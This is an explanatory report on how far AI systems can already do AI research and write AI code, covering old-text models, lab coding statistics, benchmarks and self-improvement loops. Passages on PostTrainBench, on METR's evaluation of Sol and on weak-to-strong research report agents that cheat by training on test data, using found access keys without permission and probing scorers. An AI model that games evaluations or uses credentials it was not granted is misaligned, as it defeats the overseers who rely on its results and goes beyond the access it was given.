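The test could be scored sooner if the knowledge date were set in the past, where people already know the answer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" for AGI, in which researchers would train an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." By that standard, a system capable of such a leap would already be AGI, so it could not be the pre-AGI author. If AGI needs an idea as large as relativity, no system could pass the test. But Hassabis was proposing an indicator, and a system might make one great discovery in physics and still be unable to learn an ordinary job.

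Nobody has passed the Einstein test, but several groups have trained models on old text. The largest model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. To see whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to code, the researchers gave models of this kind a few sample Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The models solved a few of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. Larger models did slightly better, but all of them did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern data. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples. In one case, talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations,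 but it is far from inventing a new kind of program.

Talkie also contained information from after its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination "by construction", but talkie could give facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books often have modern introductions, and archives misdate some documents, so later text can get into the training data. Post-training added more modern influence, because Claude models graded talkie's replies and generated practice conversations with it, and a smaller version then wrote in listicles.

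Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff close to the one Hassabis proposed. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the scanned text. In post-training, they accepted an example answer only if its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from a passage written before the cutoff. But Claude wrote the instructions paired with the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to remove every leak from scanned archives. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar effort in classical Chinese.

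To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured how much 2,344 historical events surprised each model:

surprise = −log₂(p) / B

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a short description of the event and its year, and B is the length of that text in bytes. A 60-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ scores 1 bit per byte. The models trained on old text had higher scores, meaning greater surprise, for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed comparatively flat for events from 1700 to 2025.

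This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly held, but an average over thousands of events would barely change if one important page leaked through. A single misdated page on curved spacetime could ruin an Einstein test. A test that starts in the present mostly avoids this problem, because the AI cannot have read text that nobody has written yet.

A failure by today's old-text models to find relativity would mean little. TypewriterLM answered 43 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 51 percent for a version of GPT-2 and 77 percent for a modern model about half its size. It was also trained only on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists whose work he built on published in German. Larger models would help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train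 a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

A more recent cutoff date would ease the shortage and allow a rehearsal closer to the AGI test. According to Luo and colleagues, researchers working mainly on financial forecasting have already trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Someone could take a model trained only on text from 2016 or earlier, ask it to improve on the language models of its day, and see whether it arrives at the transformer, which was published in 2017, or at something equally good. Judges could run the code it writes to train a small model, which would take little compute, and score that model on performance rather than resemblance to the transformer. The experimenters know the answer, so they would have to word the request carefully to avoid giving it away. They would also need a more capable model to write the code,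 since the largest in these families has only 4 billion weights.

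## How much of an AI system's code AI can already write

The AI taking the test has to produce a large amount of working code, whatever fixed date the organisers choose. AI systems can already do this: they write most of the code at one leading AI company, fix bugs in programs they did not write, and train small models without help. In nearly every case, though, people supply the goal and a way to score the result, and often a working program to start from.

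### Code at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into the codebase it actually uses. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines.

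The share of lines written by AI doesn't show who made the decisions, and the volume of code is also a poor measure of AI's contribution. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also somewhat too high.

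*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a family of models, reports that the company's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in six months. OpenAI concedes that such numbers do not measure research progress.

Anthropic's data on success rates are more informative. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. But Claude also judges the sessions, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Engineers also choose which tasks to give Claude, and that mix changes from month to month.

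If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, each with a 76 percent chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 6 percent of the time (0.76¹⁰). The chance would be higher for an agent that notices its failures and tries again, but lower if an early mistake goes unnoticed and spoils the later work. At Anthropic, an engineer can step in when this happens, but nobody could during the test.

People also review the code. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change first, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but it leaves the other two thirds. Claude now writes code faster than people can read it, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only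 part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose writing code used to take 60 percent of an engineer's time and AI made it eight times faster. The whole job would go about 2.1 times faster. If writing code took no time at all, the job would still go only 2.5 times faster.

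Removing human reviewers would remove the bottleneck, but we can't predict from the 80 percent figure how this would affect the code. A more relevant experiment would be to let Claude merge its own changes without human review for several months, then check whether the codebase still worked and whether Claude could still extend it.

Public tests of coding have the same limitation, because they start from programs that people designed. SWE-bench gives a model a real program and a bug report and asks for a fix that passes the project's own tests. According to Clark, the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Reed's figures on rejected solutions show that passing such tests is a lower standard than satisfying the people who maintain the software. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that this newer model scored 74.1 percent on DeepSWE,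 which consists of longer engineering tasks in real codebases.

### A training program made 52 times faster

Anthropic tests how much faster a model can make a small training program by rewriting it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. Clark reports that the best model made it 16.5 times faster that November and 30 times faster in February 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster.

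Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The program trains a small model on an ordinary processor instead of AI chips. Anthropic gives more weight to the comparisons between successive models, and between models and people, because they all start from the same code.

An OpenAI test called NanoGPT suggests how much the setup matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on those models, describes the task. An agent receives one H100 chip and a small training program, and has to reach a set level of accuracy at predicting text in as little time as possible. Its score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

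score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

A run that saves no training time scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 9.69 percent, which means training ran about 1.1 times as fast. The best human solution scored 72.38 percent, or about 3.6 times as fast. On this scale, Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up would score 98 percent.

Some of the gap may come from the two companies having tested different models, but the tasks also differ. In Anthropic's test, the new program has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one, so the model mostly looks for quicker ways to do the same job. OpenAI's test is closer to designing an AI system, because the agent can also change how the small model learns and doesn't know in advance which changes will help. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten Sol on the OpenAI test, but OpenAI still cautions that success with such a small setup does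 not show that a model could design and operate a training run at the largest scale.

### Rerunning papers, entering contests and post-training small models

Three public benchmarks cover other parts of AI development. The easiest is CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and use the output to answer questions about the results. Clark reports that the best system completed 21.5 percent of the hardest tasks in September 2024. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5 percent, and one of the benchmark's creators declared the benchmark solved.

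Getting another researcher's code to run is useful and can be difficult, but researchers have already had the idea, written the program and established what it should produce. An agent could score 100 percent without being able to write any of the programs it runs.

MLE-bench requires more original code. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. An agent must prepare the data, choose a type of model, train it and submit predictions. Its score is the share of contests in which its entry would have won a medal. The best score rose from 16.9 percent in October 2024 to 64.4 percent in February 2026. The later system ran Google's Gemini 3 inside a program that searched through many possible solutions.

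The organisers of these contests have already defined the problem, collected the data and chosen a measure of success. OpenAI has since replaced many of the easier contests with ones from 2025 and 2026, and it now ranks each entry against strong solutions that it generated with extra computing power. The revised scores therefore measure something different from the 64.4 percent.

PostTrainBench is the most relevant of the three because the agent's product is a language model. The agent gets a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve its score on a particular benchmark. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and write the code. According to Epoch AI's guide to the test, *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets no starter code or human help, and the final score averages results for four base models on seven benchmarks.

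*PostTrainBench* reports a score of 23.2 percent for the best agent, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. According to Clark, the best agents scored between 25 and 28 percent by April 2026, which he describes as about half of the improvement that people achieve. Those scores are about half of the developers' score, but the agents' share of the improvement was smaller if the models could already answer some questions before post-training.

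OpenAI's shortened version, PostTrainBench Lite, measures the improvement directly:

score = (S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base)

S_trial is the result for the agent's model, S_base for the untouched base model, and S_instruct for the developer's own post-trained version. OpenAI limits each score to between 0 and 1, so an agent that matches the developer scores 1 and an agent that beats the developer scores no higher. With five hours per run, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 50.3 percent and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 51.5 percent. An average of about half could mean that the agents got halfway on every task, or that they matched the developers on half the tasks and scored 0 on the rest.

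Comparisons with human work are somewhat unfair to both sides. The developers had far more than the agents' ten hours and one chip, but they were building assistants for general use, while each agent had to improve its model on only one benchmark at a time. That narrow focus sometimes puts the agents ahead. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma 3 model to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. An AI writing an AGI would need the broader skill, because the AGI would have to do well at jobs that nobody listed in advance.

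*PostTrainBench* describes agents that cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model its developer had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. OpenAI scores any run zero if an AI judge detects cheating. An agent working unsupervised on an AGI codebase would have similar opportunities to pass its evaluation code's checks without doing the real work.

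### Post-training larger models

In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in its own family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the prompt told Sol to find the right training settings, pick suitable chips, start the job and check that it was running properly. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later clarified that most of the settings already existed, because people had used them to post-train Sol. Sol adapted them for a smaller model, which Liu thought would have taken two senior researchers perhaps two more weeks. This is a good example of AI taking over real engineering at a leading company, but Sol started with nearly complete instructions.

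In an experiment at Amazon, the AI had more to work out. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that post-trained one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models, with 30 billion weights, over several weeks. The researchers entered the result in a public contest to improve the model's performance on logic puzzles. It scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026. Earlier public demonstrations of autonomous AI research had mostly used models around the size of GPT-2, with about 124 million weights.

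The system worked in four rounds:

1. Eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of a working training program that people had written and checked. One agent ran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance. The others each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a different training schedule.
2. The agents edited the code, started training jobs, fixed errors and tested the resulting models. They kept no memory from earlier rounds.
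3. Another agent collected the results and looked up the scores on the contest's public leaderboard.
4. A supervising agent used this report to write the research plan for the next round. It could not alter a set of permanent rules that people had written.

Shi and colleagues say that nobody intervened between the writing of the starting program and the final submission. The development score in this table comes from the system's own internal test, and the leaderboard score comes from the contest:

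| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3 the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness. They raised its internal score on these from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but its leaderboard score barely changed. Giving the equation puzzles less weight lowered the internal score but not the leaderboard score. The supervising agent then asked for changes that would improve the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the development score, and round 4 produced the best result of the campaign.

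Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, because the system stopped trusting its own measure of success. That skill is valuable, and many human researchers have been slower to notice that they were optimising the wrong number. But the permanent rules already required the supervising agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores, so people had supplied the principle and the system worked out how it applied. In Cao and Yang's terms, the system revised an inner standard while an outer one stayed fixed. Without the leaderboard, it would have had no sign that the 0.93 was misleading.

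Most of the final score came from the starting program, which reached 0.80. The agents added six points, and the best human entry was only one point higher. Because the system consulted the public leaderboard after every round, its final score may be slightly inflated. The last two rounds added only a point each, and the experiment has been run only once on this model.

People also contributed before the run began. Shi and colleagues first tried a design modelled on a human research team, in which separate agents for data, training and evaluation passed work to one another. It failed because unnoticed changes accumulated along the way, so nobody could tell which change had helped. They replaced it with identical agents that always returned to the same starting program. An AI taking the test would have to make that sort of correction to its own way of working.

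The same system also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. Shi and colleagues had no human results to compare with these runs, so they claim only that the process ran from beginning to end.

Other attempts have gone less well. *RSIGym* (2026) reports experiments in which agents try to improve AI systems. In one run, an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, tried to improve itself. Its score on six tasks rose from 0.58 to 0.75 after training on 472 examples, but training on 856 examples brought it back to 0.58, and the run ended with no overall gain. In another run, an agent expanded its training data from 45 records to 1,691 and saw no improvement. It eventually found that its data format had merged the model's reasoning with its answers, so the trained models had learned not to reason. A corrected version scored about twice as high, but still no better than the system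 the agent had started with.

In that second run, the code did what its author intended, but the intention was wrong, so no ordinary test for bugs would have caught the mistake. *Athanor* (2026), which presents a system for autonomous post-training, argues that as agents become more intelligent, the main difficulty shifts from thinking of plausible ideas to carrying them out and verifying them. It also notes that published reports usually give the final recipe and leave out most of the experiments that led to it. The library available to the AI in the test would therefore contain many good recipes but few records of the failures that taught people to prefer them.

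### OpenAI's index of self-improvement

OpenAI combines several tests of AI development into one number, which it calls the RSI Index, after recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent, 16.2 points more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI published these figures in July 2026 with the scores on four tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
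| KernelGen 1P | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| **RSI Index** | **41.7%** | **41.9%** | **56.3%** | **57.9%** |

The debugging test contains 41 real faults from OpenAI's experiments. Experienced researchers took hours or days to resolve each fault. In KernelGen 1P, an agent writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware, using reference materials and automatic tests of speed and correctness.

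Sol's score of 57.9 percent isn't a measure of its progress toward recursive self-improvement, because the tests have different scales, and 100 percent on NanoGPT would mean training a model in no time. OpenAI doesn't explain the index's formula, so outsiders can't tell which abilities account for a rise. A plain average of Sol's four scores is 47.3 percent, so OpenAI must weight the tests unequally, rescale them or include others. Luna scores slightly higher on the index than GPT-5.5, even though it does worse on three of the four tests and only marginally better on the other.

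The separate scores are more useful. They show that Sol can find most of the faults in a research codebase and write fast low-level code, but still struggles to improve a training method. OpenAI also reports that the agents often reverted to a narrow set of strategies on PostTrainBench Lite. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also examined Sol and judged that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR had trouble measuring Sol's ability on long software tasks because the model cheated unusually often.

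The tables in OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra do not include the index, but the model's system card reports a debugging score of 78.05 percent, or 32 of the 41 faults. That was below the level OpenAI associates with a "High" rating for self-improvement, which is one step below Critical, the top level in its safety framework. GPT-6.2 Astra received the High rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The rating is evidence of rapid progress within a year, but it comes from tests in which OpenAI supplies the tasks and knows how to score them.

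### A coding agent that writes itself

Few of these tests ask an AI to write a whole system of its own kind. Martin Monperrus tried this on a small scale. As Monperrus, in *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, explains, the experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent.
2. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, turned the specification into a working Python program without needing a single correction.
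3. The new program received the same specification and wrote a coding agent that also satisfied it.

Monperrus puts this in symbols. Let F(s, a) be the program that agent a writes when it receives the specification s. Then

a₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

a₁ = F(s, a₀)

Monperrus claims that a₁ and a₀ are equivalent, in the sense that both pass the same tests of the specification. Programmers have long used a similar milestone for compilers. A compiler that can translate its own source code can handle at least one substantial program.

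An AI has therefore already written all the code for a system that can write code, and people contributed little beyond the request. But such a coding agent is a fairly thin layer around a language model. It passes requests to the model, runs the commands the model returns and sends back the results. The ability to program is in the model's weights, which neither agent wrote or trained. With nanochat's model instead, the same Python program would be almost useless. The codebase in the AGI test has to include the code that produces the weights.

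The experiment is also meant to produce an agent that behaves like the original. Since a₁ does what a₀ does, later generations should do the same, and Monperrus says that the sequence "converges immediately". But an AI that writes an AGI has to produce something more capable than itself. The second agent would be better only if someone improved the specification. Monperrus likewise argues that the specification matters most and that the code has become disposable.

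A longer specification can describe a more elaborate system. Monperrus mentions Attractor, a coding agent from the company StrongDM. Its public repository contains only a specification of about 34,900 words, and users have a coding agent of their choice write the code. But both specifications describe a kind of program that already existed, so a language model could draw on many accounts of how it works, whereas no such accounts exist for an AGI.

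### Copying a program that already exists

An AI doesn't need a specification if it has a finished program to imitate. Companies usually ship commercial software as a binary, the machine instructions a compiler produces, without the source code programmers wrote. Reconstructing the source code from the binary is called decompilation, and it used to take skilled people a very long time.

OpenAI measures a related skill with SRE-Bench, in which an agent must work out the logic of a program from its binary. The 262 binaries come from 19 private programs, so a model cannot recall the source from its training data. GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent.

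404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that had previously taken teams of volunteers years. On October 15 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. A commercial game is a much larger program than nanochat, so these projects are further evidence that the quantity of code is no longer a serious obstacle.

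TechSpot explained in the same month that the task suits AI agents well because software can automatically check the rebuilt game against the original. An agent can guess the source code for one small function, compile it and compare the resulting instructions with those in the game. If they differ, the agent can see where and revise its guess. It doesn't need to know why the original programmers wrote the function that way or judge the game's quality. Each match is permanent progress, and thousands of agents can work on different functions at once.

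An AI writing the first AGI would have no finished program to compare its work with. It could check that its code ran and that each part met the design, but those checks would not show whether the design was right for general intelligence. The closest thing to a finished program is the human brain, but nobody has a readable copy of the brain's "program", and an agent can't compile a guess at one small part and check it against the original.

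## Whether AI can supply the research ideas itself

There is no finished AGI to copy, so an AI taking the test would have to decide what to build, which experiments to run and which results to believe. In 2026, several groups gave agents research problems with no known solution to see how well AI can do this.

### Weak models that teach strong ones

Anthropic published one such experiment in April 2026, on an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train models whose work they cannot fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task properly without copying its teacher's mistakes.

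Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. They scored each training method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

share recovered = (S_method − S_weak) / (S_strong − S_weak)

S_method is the student's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, S_weak is the teacher's accuracy, and S_strong is the accuracy of a student that learned from correct answers. A method scores 0 if the student is no better than its teacher.

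Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each copy ran code in its own workspace, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. People gave each copy a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training examples, but no procedure. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, their best method recovered 97 percent of the gap. The work cost about $18,000.

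One agent estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, weighed the teacher's answers against the student's initial answers, and trained the student on the resulting best guesses. This recovered 78 percent of the gap. Another agent recovered 75 percent by keeping only the training examples whose labels agreed with those of examples the student represented similarly internally. The statistical tools behind both methods are well known, but nobody told the agents to combine them in this way, and some of the agents succeeded in directions where the researchers had expected failure. Such work would be good for a doctoral student.

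The comparison with people somewhat favors the agents, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents fit their methods to the test. For a fairer check, the team applied the two best methods to other subjects. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, and the coding figure was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

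The researchers also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's initial opinions was too crude, and they tried only one method. Even so, they conclude that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

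Some agents cheated. In mathematics, one bypassed the teacher because the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. Others found the right answer by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks.

A few vague starting directions from people raised the score by roughly 30 points. Nine copies that received none soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored a little under 69 percent, almost three times the human score. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, but this worked much worse than the vague directions. The test would not allow directions from people, though on this problem the agents could have beaten the two researchers without them.

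### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. If experiments take little time and compute, agents can find by brute force what a researcher with good taste would have guessed, but an agent that can run only five has to choose them well. Brute force was possible here because each training run took less than two hours and ended in a clear score. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually suitable.

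To measure that skill, Anthropic picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers had led a session with Claude astray, using records from January to March 2026. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's suggestion was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

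Anthropic warns that the comparison is uneven because it includes only cases in which the human choice had room for improvement. Another researcher, seeing the same 129 moments for the first time, might have won 80 percent of them. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well. The trend is more informative, since all the models faced the same hard cases. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than its predecessor, which is probably more than luck. But the judge was also Claude, and it may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

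Anthropic thinks taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The study gives this some support, but only for small decisions. In each session, a person had already chosen the problem and done part of the work.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes between judging a proposed research direction and coming up with one. Models still seem poor at judging. The survey describes a test that used 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Twelve leading models overestimated how sound the proposals were. Coming up with directions is harder to test. It includes noticing that a question is no longer worth asking even though work on it still earns good scores, and researchers cannot detect this problem from the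 scores.

### Experiments that run overnight

The simplest automated researcher is autoresearch, which Karpathy (2026) released in March. It gives an agent a cut-down version of nanochat that trains on one chip. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change only if the result improved, and then tries another. A night of this produces a log of experiments and, with luck, a better model.

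The program measures success by how well the model predicts new text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. In Karpathy's demonstration, the figure fell from about 0.991 to 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials, an improvement of roughly 1.3 percent. The same loop works on other software. Willison (2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive used a variant to find dozens of small optimisations that made the company's template engine 53 percent faster.

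An agent can make such gains by having ideas or merely by adjusting numbers until something works. To find out how much the ideas contributed, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with older search programs that use no knowledge of language models. The older programs could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step, while the agents in this comparison could rewrite the training code. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of training time and ran it three times.

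| Method | Average best result (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.991 |
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a search method from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Older search method combined with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE, a fifteen-year-old method, keeps track of which settings have done well and tries more like them. It adjusted 14 settings, while Claude could change anything in the program. The two effectively tied, since TPE's lead was far smaller than the variation between runs. The combination beat both, so Claude's knowledge was useful, but mostly as a supplement to systematic search. Five minutes of training on a tiny model may also be too little to reveal the benefit of a good new idea.

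### Changing how a model learns

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *AI4AI-Bench* whether agents tune a training method or redesign it. In nanochat's training rule, θ ← θ − η∇L, changing the step size η is tuning. Replacing L or the rule itself is redesign, because it changes how the model learns. Chi and colleagues consider redesigns the most important changes for recursive self-improvement, because every later training run can benefit from them.

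They gave agents ten research codebases, each of which uses a different family of training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the algorithm, with a rough score to guide it. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the result with a test the agent could not use. A submission that beat the original algorithm scored

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (q − q₀) / (q* − q₀)

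where q is the quality of the new model, q₀ that of the model the original code produces, and q* a perfect result. Matching the original therefore scores 0.1 and perfection scores 1.

Across 290 attempts by six AI systems, the average was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the code it started with.

Another language model then sorted the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 that made a recognisable change, 141 kept the same learning method and altered things like training time and step size. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and they averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems attempt such changes more often, which explains some of the difference. At the lowest reasoning setting, only 8 percent of submissions changed the learning method, compared with 64 percent at the highest. Agents that rarely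 redesign an algorithm may therefore be able to try, but only do so when they have enough time to think.

The low scores are weaker evidence against AI's research ability than they seem. A perfect score would require answering every question correctly or predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no algorithm could do. Chi and colleagues also did not have people attempt the tasks, so nobody knows what a good researcher would have scored in four hours.

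One of the better submissions came from a task to shrink a language model by deleting some of its weights in a single pass. The agent added two rounds of training after the deletion, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 53.4 to just over 13. Other strong submissions came from a task in which a model learned by trial and error. Several agents decided that imitation would work better, so they generated many puzzle boards, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves, which earned a perfect score.

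Neither technique is new, and someone who wanted a method without training could object that the first agent solved an easier problem. Still, questioning how a problem is set up is a research skill, and these agents did it without prompting. Similarly, *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* describes how Claude Code found structure in a problem that the original researchers had not exploited. Gains on published work are fairly common, though uneven. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved on published models by an average of 10.4 percent across 20 scientific benchmarks, but two benchmarks accounted for more than half of the total gain.

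Programs that search specifically for learning algorithms go further. Chen and colleagues mention POISE, which discovers new algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning. People built POISE and told it what to look for, so it shows that machines can find new learning methods once someone has decided to change the learning method.

### Agents that rewrite a research agent

The next step is to apply the same loop to the agent doing the research. The startup Weco did this with a system called AIDE². It first reported the results in July 2026, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the same work in full. The system has two agents, an outer one that rewrites code and an inner one whose code it rewrites:

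1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent, with their grades, and proposes a change to the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of AI research tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. It can see a public score for its solutions as it goes.
3. The system grades those solutions on hidden data and averages the results.
4. If the average beats the previous best, the new version takes its place and becomes the code that the outer agent edits next.

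The fixed budget prevents a version from winning by using more resources, and the hidden data makes it harder to win by gaming the public score.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. Weco then tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. The agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four.

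The outer agent's accepted changes are sensible engineering that recombines known techniques well, but none is the kind of idea that the missing-ideas case is about. The first version always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The last version spreads its effort over five strategies, using a formula from 2002 to balance new approaches against proven ones, and periodically tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Another addition, a rule against picking solutions with lucky scores, never changed the agent's choice.

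The final agent also cheated less than the first, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains survived in a real training program. The first agent's gains failed this check in 55 percent of 38 cases, and the final agent's in 32 percent. The human-built agent's gains failed in 39 percent, only about three cases more than the final agent's. *Welcome to July 15, 2026*, an Innermost Loop newsletter covering Weco's original announcement, reported a drop from 63 to 34 percent.

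The loop is less recursive than its name suggests. Weco's staff built the outer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and did not change during the main run. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights also stayed fixed. AIDE² rewrites only the instructions, memory and search procedure around the language model.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent was better at making improvements, in what they call an ignition test. They put one of the discovered agents in the outer role and compared it with the human-built one over three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but they call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

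Huxiu's Chinese overview from late September, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), likewise finds no good public evidence that any improved system has become better at making further improvements. Yet *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts 114 studies that ran an improvement loop and tested the result, and 90 of them describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

Zhengyao Jiang, a researcher at Weco, argues that such loops still need people, who now design the tests and the framework within which an agent searches (AI Engineer, 2026). In one run, a loosely designed interface let test data leak to the agent in 13 ways, and a stricter one ended the cheating. An AI taking the test would have to design that stricter interface itself.

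### What happens without a reliable score

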